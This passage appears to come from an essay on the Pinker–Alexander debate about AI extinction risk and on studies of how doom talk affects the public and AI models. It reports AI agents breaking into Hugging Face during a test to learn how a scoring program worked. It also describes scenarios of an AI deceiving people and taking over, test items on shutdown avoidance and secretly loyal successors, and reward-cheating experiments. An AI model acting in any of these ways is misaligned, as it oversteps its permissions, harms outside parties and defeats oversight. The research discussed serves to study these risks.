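The joke refutes the claim that "superintelligence" is meaningless, but it doesn't show how much a superintelligence could do. Something can be bigger than a person and still be unable to do things a person can, such as climb stairs. Alexander accepts that today's models are better than people at many things and worse at others, but says that if they keep improving, they will eventually overtake people even at their weaker skills. That is true of every ability that keeps improving, but some abilities may be harder to train. Companies can train a model to write code because a computer can immediately check whether the code runs. They have no such quick check for keeping a conspiracy going for three years, so progress there could be much slower.

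His evidence also doesn't refute the second half of Pinker's argument, that however intelligent a system is, it has to find out facts. Amodei made the same point when he predicted that biology would speed up tenfold rather than a hundredfold. The July break-in shows that AI agents can do some of the finding out themselves, since on METR's account they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how a scoring program worked. But experiments on people and factories take longer than experiments on software, which take seconds, and that may be the best reason to doubt the pace of "AI 2027".

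Pinker held his position in November. According to the literary scholar Hollis Robbins, he still calls intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) writes in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and awards him the point, then takes half of it back because he spent fifty pages on it. But a language model is also a mechanism, or a great many of them, and one training process can improve them all together. Pinker may therefore be right about what intelligence is and still have no reason to expect AI progress to stop.

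### Does it want to dominate?

Pinker says a machine more capable than people at everything that matters would not necessarily want to rule them. He thinks scenarios like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In his view, evolution gave some animals that drive, but nobody has to build it into a machine. He had argued this in his 2018 book, and in the 2022 debate he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

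That phrase dismayed readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* who admired Pinker's books. One was surprised that after years of debate Pinker showed no sign of knowing about instrumental convergence, the argument that resources and survival help with almost any goal. Another wondered, more charitably, whether anyone had written a good introduction that he was likely to have come across.

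Neither side thinks that intelligence itself includes a desire for power. People who warn about AI risk expect a machine to acquire power because power would help it achieve its other goals. Pinker's point about evolution is correct but doesn't answer that argument. According to Robbins, Alexander thinks a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended. She accepts this but denies that a machine wants anything.

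The Hugging Face break-in partly supports both Pinker and Alexander. The agents had no dominance hierarchy to climb, and as far as METR could tell they were trying to do well on a test. They still broke into another company to get information they could use, which is the kind of instrumental behaviour that Pinker's critics had described. But nothing METR reported suggests that the agents sought control of Hugging Face for its own sake or had any plan beyond the test. An AI like Consensus-1 would have to pursue a goal for years while hiding it. Evidence that agents keep gathering access or money after a task has ended would be much more worrying than another break-in during a task.

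Pinker and Alexander also disagree about whether a machine could suffer. According to Robbins, Pinker calls concern about this "depraved". Alexander mentions a "pain vector", a pattern inside a model that researchers associate with pain, and compares the sceptics to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. The pattern might only be the model's record of how people write about pain, as Robbins has Rand say, but the danger is the same either way.

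### Chips, power stations and patience

AI depends on people to make its chips and generate its electricity. Robbins reports that Pinker regards this dependence as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over control voluntarily.

"AI 2027" is built around this point. Its AI cures diseases and makes everyone rich before killing them because it needs people until robots can mine the ore, make the chips and repair the power stations. People build those robots willingly, because the robots are profitable and the AI seems to be on their side. The protection Pinker describes is real, but it lasts only until machines have taken over the last essential job.

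How long it would take to build a self-sufficient robot economy is a question about industry rather than minds. In the race ending, it takes two or three years from the arrival of superintelligence. The most advanced chips depend on thousands of suppliers, on machines that only one company in the Netherlands can make, and on skills that nobody has written down. Being able to unplug an AI is less reassuring if a superintelligence could build such an economy in three years than if it is 30 years away, which would give people many chances to notice that something is wrong. Even an AI that couldn't survive on its own could do terrible harm if it didn't care about surviving or had misjudged its position.

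### Numbers as moods

Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, which Pinker says is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Robbins quotes Pinker describing such figures as "moods with decimal points". Pinker repeated the complaint on the sceptic Michael Shermer's podcast on 27 November. The episode page, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), asks where these "precise-sounding estimates" come from.

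Alexander's figure has changed enough to give the joke some force. It was 33% in 2023 and 20% in June 2026, and Robbins gives it as 25 to 30% in the autumn. Rubio's odds come from a market in which people lose money if they are wrong, and no such market can exist for extinction. But "preposterous" also implies a number, close to zero, which is harder to check because Pinker doesn't state it.

In a March 2023 statement, posted on Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker had explained why he thinks the number is low. He said that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". He thinks they picked up the habit from parts of the effective altruism movement, which he accuses of moving on from fighting malaria to filling the galaxy with simulated minds. Cowen, who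 posted the statement, called it harsh but said his own view was not far from it.

Long chains do lose probability quickly. If doom requires six things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, then the chance of all six is:

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

That is about Alexander's estimate. If each link has a 50% chance, the result is 1.6%. So the number of links doesn't show that the conclusion is preposterous, and the result depends heavily on whether one thinks each step is likely or merely possible. The chain also gives the risk of only one route to disaster, and if there are several, their chances roughly add up. Pinker would have to say which links he puts well below 80%. Two good candidates are domination and self-sufficient machines, since he has doubts about both.

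### Safety engineering or a slower race

Pinker and Alexander are closer on practical matters than their tone suggests. Robbins observes that both think the technology is dangerous and want to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. IT之家 reports that the dangers Pinker takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. In his opinion, doom scenarios don't help with these, but careful safety engineering does if it includes independent oversight, accountability and human control. Most risk advocates would agree with those three conditions, and Amodei's request for outside evaluators is an example of independent oversight.

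In the September letter, Pinker also concedes that he did not expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly, which may matter more than his concession about language models. He adds that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had been warning about it. In 2018 his confidence rested partly on the good habits of engineers. If the companies don't have those habits, somebody outside has to impose them. Pinker accepts this for ordinary dangers, and he doesn't need to believe in Consensus-1 to want it done before agents break into anything else.

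Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether better engineering would be enough. Alexander wants more safety research, but also limits on computing power and an international agreement to slow AI down. According to Robbins, Alexander sees two acceptable long-run outcomes: alignment research succeeds, or people permanently forbid minds smarter than their own. Alexander thinks a slowdown would give the engineering time to work, while Pinker thinks it would give up benefits to avoid a danger he finds far-fetched.

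Alexander does not support stopping AI development under all conditions, and some on his own side criticised him for it. In a post called "Against SURA" he criticised campaigners who want companies and countries to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He prefers to work for a global pause (which he calls Plan A) while preparing for the likely case that it fails (Plan C). In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's argument that when the most careful people leave the companies, a pause may become more likely, but everyone is in more danger if no pause comes.

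Let a be the chance of getting a global pause. The chance of survival is then:

a × (survival with a pause) + (1 − a) × (survival without one)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a pause is 10%, and that people have a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 60% chance without one. Their overall chance of survival is 63%. A campaign of resignations that doubled the chance of a pause, but cut survival without one to 50%, would lower the overall chance to 58%. If survival without a pause were only 10% to begin with, and the campaign halved that while still doubling the chance of a pause, the overall chance would rise from 18% to 22%. People who agree about every effect of the campaign can therefore disagree about whether to join it, and the more pessimistic ones have more reason to join.

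Mowshowitz finds this too clever. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and tell others to stop, unless they have an extremely good reason not to. He also says people who leave the big companies and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Coxon was a junior researcher, and within weeks of his resignation Congress was discussing what he had said.

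## Tests of what doom talk does, 2023 to 2026

The response to Coxon suggests that at least some people who hear that AI may kill everyone try to do something about it. But one resignation can't show how most people react, and critics make the broader claims that doom talk makes the public give up, that it holds AI back, and that precaution of this kind has already killed people elsewhere. Some add that stories about murderous machines may teach real ones to misbehave. Researchers have tested parts of all these claims.

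### Do warnings make people give up?

Pinker feared that people who hear too much about catastrophe become resigned, and Amodei called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling. Nobody appears to have tested this directly for AI, by warning people about extinction and then measuring whether they feel hopeless or powerless, though a few studies come close.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, reports an experiment for a master's degree at Oxford that randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One article covered only the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

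The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. They also expressed a stronger intention than the control group to look for more information and to start a conversation about the risks in the next six months, the opposite of what would be expected if fear made people give up. The hopeful article had a similar effect on these intentions, and both effects were fairly small. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the frightening one raised support for a six-month pause the most.

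Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support regulation, but so were readers who thought regulation would work. A warning that offers no remedy might therefore have a different effect, but none of the articles told readers that nothing could help. Johanna also asks for caution in interpreting the results, because the study tested too many things without solid hypotheses. A commenter added that because the study used only one article for each emotion, some other feature of an article could explain its effect. People also often fail to do what they say they will.

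The Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026 had a gloomier message, since the discussion centred on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Wilson got a similar response in a small pilot study, in which people read an explanation of superintelligence for three minutes. More than half became at least moderately more concerned, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. Neither study had a control group, and people can want governments to act while having no hope that they will.

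Some campaigners complain instead that hardly anyone responds to warnings of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans that October about 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last.

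This method only ranks messages. Someone inspired to sign a petition by all 18 messages could give the same answers as someone inspired by none, so last place doesn't show that talk of extinction discourages anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They note that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If they are right, most people who hear that AI may kill everyone think about something else instead of despairing or campaigning. The paper comes from campaign and policy groups, and it recommends a strategy as well as testing one.

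What people believe about the apocalypse may matter more than how likely they think it is. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports a psychological study in which the kind of doomsday belief people held predicted whether they wanted to prevent global threats, including AI, or ignore them. One of the psychologists, Matthew Billet, told the German broadcaster DW that people who believe that "your actions matter" and that a utopia will follow can tolerate threats that distress others. The study is correlational, so people who already like to act may prefer beliefs that give them something to do.

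Economists have offered a reason why even a perfectly rational person might give up. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it, because people who expect a short future become impatient. A simplified version shows how this could happen. Let r be the rate at which someone discounts each future year for ordinary reasons, and h the yearly chance of extinction. The whole future is then worth this many years of life today:

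1 / (r + h)

If r is 2% and h is 0.1%, a benefit that lasts indefinitely is worth about 48 times its yearly value. If h is 5%, it is worth only 14 times its yearly value, so a frightened person would pay less than a third as much for it.

Safety research is unusual, however, because it changes h, the risk itself. Halving the smaller risk adds about one year to the value of the future, while halving the larger one adds eight, so the more frightened person has much more reason to pay for the research. But if the research can remove only a tenth of a percentage point from either risk, it is worth 2.4 years to the calm person and 0.2 to the frightened one. A high estimate of the risk discourages effort only if people also think that effort will remove very little of it, which was the worry about Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post.

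Psychologists have measured how climate messages affect hope, which offers an analogy for AI doom talk. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* describes a randomised trial in which 932 adolescents saw positive, negative or neutral material in a short video exercise. The positive group became more hopeful on six of 11 questions, the neutral group on two and the negative group on none. Differences in what the adolescents intended to do were not statistically significant, so people's hopes can change without any measurable change in their plans. The analogy is loose because a teenager worried about the climate can eat less meat or take the bus, and there is no obvious equivalent for AI.

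Warnings may also harm people who don't give up. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, suggests that experts' warnings and media stories can strengthen persistent, poorly defined fears about the future. It offers doctors a way to classify these fears but does not measure how common they are.

It would not be hard to test directly for resignation. Researchers could give two groups the same estimate of the danger, tell one group about a measure that might help and tell the other that nothing will help, then check a month later how many people in each group had written to a legislator.

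### Do they distract people from present harms?

Critics of the AI industry say that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. This is the best-tested claim about the effects of doom talk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

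In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, compared with the control group. The same headlines also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. In the third experiment, the effect on the catastrophe rating was about the same size, but the effect on the rating for immediate harms was smaller and could have been due to chance.

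One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

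Reading five headlines is far less exposure than three years of news coverage. The experiments also measured people's worries, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open how doom talk affects research funding and regulators' priorities. Institutions face a harder trade-off than worried individuals do, because they can't spend the same money on two problems. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses this question of resources and gives its answer in the title.

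### Has doom talk slowed AI?

AI development appeared to boom between 2023 and 2026. No leading laboratory stopped in response to the pause letter, and Google announced Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, before the end of 2023. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $150 billion in 2023 and well over $200 billion in 2024, much of it in data centres. By the autumn of 2026, Pinker and Alexander were arguing about GPT-6.

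The main laws in force ask developers for information far more often than they tell them to stop:

| Rules | What they require | Main motive |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act, duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | Technical documents and a summary of training data; for the largest models, risk assessments and incident reports | Safety and rights, including catastrophic risk |
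| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Catastrophic risk |
| China's rules on generative AI, from August 2023 | Security assessments and registration for many public services | Control of political content, among other things |
| American export controls, from October 2022 | Limits on selling advanced AI chips to China | Military and economic rivalry |

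Only the export controls directly limit how much computing power a developer can get, and their purpose is to hold back China, not AI. Doom talk most influenced the California law, which passed after Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The law requires developers to publish a safety plan, which a company that spends billions on data centres can easily afford. Italy's privacy regulator imposed one of the most severe restrictions on a chatbot in a Western country when it blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, but it did so because of how OpenAI handled personal data, not because of extinction risk.

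The clearest example of a company holding back came in 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release its latest model. It made that decision after the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents, so the case is poor evidence that talk alone restrains companies. Years of warnings may have made OpenAI take the incidents more seriously, and they helped create organisations like METR that could investigate them. But even a company that had never heard of the alignment problem would have good reason to hold back a product if its software had attacked another firm.

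Public opposition to AI is also real, though fear of extinction explains little of it. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March and found that 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade, and 17% positively. Almost two thirds said the government had done too little to regulate it. These answers are pessimistic, but people who had given up would hardly ask for more rules. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) attributes the backlash to worries about jobs, electricity bills, the environment and the wealthy getting richer. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, and that Americans were also concerned about data centres.

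Those worries could slow AI considerably if towns refuse permission for data centres. But a household that opposes a data centre because of its electricity bill or water supply would oppose an aluminium smelter for the same reasons. Attributing such refusals to risk advocates would exaggerate the advocates' influence, as Sacks did when he blamed their donors for the public's distrust.

This evidence doesn't rule out that doom talk has affected the pace of AI, because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without it. If annual spending would have grown by 70% a year and fear reduced this to 60%, spending after three years would be 4.1 times its starting level instead of 4.9. That is a sixth less, but it would still look like a boom.

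Doom talk could also speed up AI development, because fear of a careless rival helped lead to OpenAI's founding, and talk of enormous power attracts investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that doom talk increased investment and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. To separate the effect of doom talk from that of ChatGPT, a researcher would need a comparable place where people built AI without anyone warning about it, but everyone who builds the most advanced models has heard the warnings.

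### What nuclear caution cost Germany and Japan

Economists who study nuclear power can estimate what would have happened without closures, because they know which power stations closed and which replaced them. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany shut almost half its reactors immediately and planned to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal-fired power stations and imports filled most of the gap. They estimated the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the figure of 1,100 deaths a year behind that estimate.

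The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), puts the cost lower, at €3 to €8 billion a year. It estimates the effects of the closures using hourly data from power stations and a machine-learning model. Most of the cost still comes from air pollution deaths. Techno-optimists who quote the 1,100 deaths are therefore using the earlier version. The cost estimates also depend on the value that economists place on a life. Dividing 70% of $12 billion by 1,100 gives about $7.6 million for each death.

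Even the lower estimate makes the policy hard to defend as protection against accidents. If another accident like Fukushima cost €300 billion, more than Japan's official estimate for the original, the closures would have to prevent one every 40 to 100 years to be worth €3 to €8 billion a year. About ten reactors had closed by the end of the period studied, so each would have to be dangerous enough to have a disaster every 400 to 1,000 years. Reactors worldwide have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, with two disasters on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, so the German reactors would have to be at least ten times as dangerous as the world average.

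After the Fukushima accident, Japan stopped all its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose, so people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues cite projections of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. They say that deaths from higher prices probably exceeded the combined total within four years, if their results apply to the whole country. The evacuation deaths are hard to classify, because moving frail people out of hospitals was also a precaution. If they count as deaths from caution, then caution killed far more people than radiation did. But the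 evacuation also prevented some radiation deaths, so nobody can simply subtract one figure from the other. The abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still reports the cold-weather deaths but drops the claim that they outnumbered deaths from the accident.

The evidence from both countries therefore supports the old argument about victims nobody can identify. Voters could see the wrecked reactors at Fukushima on television, but nobody could point to any particular German pensioner killed by the extra coal smoke. Techno-optimists are right to expect similar victims if governments delay a medical AI that works.

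Germany and Japan, however, shut down nuclear reactors that had run for decades, and both had to replace the electricity immediately with something dirtier. A pause in training larger AI models would leave the existing ones running. Its victims would be people whom a future model would have saved, and estimating their number requires a forecast of medical progress rather than the hourly power station data used for reactors. The economists could also put an upper limit on the damage from a reactor accident, because the worst ones had already happened. The dispute about superintelligence is largely about whether any such limit exists. People who are sure that AI can do no more damage than a reactor accident can treat the German result as a warning against a pause, but everyone else needs the models of delay, whose inputs are uncertain.

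### Can doom stories make AI behave worse?

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet (pretraining), and is then trained further to be a helpful assistant (post-training). When someone addresses the finished model as an AI, it may draw on training text about how AIs behave. Much of that text, written by people ranging from novelists to alignment researchers, is about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, helped popularise the worry, known as "self-fulfilling misalignment", that such text could make models less safe. He said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

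*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training small language models from scratch on text that differed only in its material about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. A second learned from web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which cut about 9% of the documents. A third learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave badly, and a fourth from the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave well. The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text and included news articles, research papers and film summaries.

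To measure behaviour, the researchers wrote 4,174 short scenarios with the help of another AI. Each offers a good action and a bad one that would help with many possible goals, for instance by getting the AI more resources or protecting it from shutdown. In one scenario, which comes from a passage in "AI 2027", the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect would spread to new situations.

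The models chose the bad action this often before post-training:

| What the model had read | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, which supports the hypothesis. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, so the improvement can't show how much harm comes from risk advocates and how much from Hollywood. Adding stories of bad AIs had a much weaker effect, and none on the scenarios without matching documents.

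The small rise from 45% to 51% may only mean that the extra stories removed a weak preference for good actions, since a model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time. The model could still have strong preferences in particular scenarios that cancel out in the average. The large effect came from stories about good AIs, and it carried over to scenarios that none of the stories covered.

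Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, including many examples of safe behaviour. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model trained on stories about good AIs did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories about bad AIs ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added such stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived post-training, so the timing of the text may matter as well as the amount.

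In a related experiment that Anthropic reported in January 2025, its researchers trained a model on invented documents about AIs that cheat to earn rewards. The model became more inclined to cheat, though normal post-training removed the worst of this behaviour. Stories about well-behaved AIs may not prevent the kind of spread that Amodei described, in which cheating led Claude to misbehave in other ways. Tice and colleagues found that their method did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

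Their models were far smaller than the leading ones and only answered questions with two choices, so the results cover what a model says it would do, not what it would do as an agent with access to a computer. The researchers also didn't use the newer training methods that reward a model for solving long problems. Such training might outweigh the effect of what a model has read about AI, or it might give the model goals that didn't come from any story. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how a test worked, and a model can learn that high scores bring rewards without reading science fiction.

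The experiment gives AI companies more reason to add good examples than to ask risk advocates to keep quiet. The added stories worked much better than the filter and lowered scores on ordinary ability tests by an average of only two to four percentage points. Many of the stories describe an AI that considers deceiving people or resisting shutdown and decides against it, so writing one requires explaining what the AI could have done wrong.
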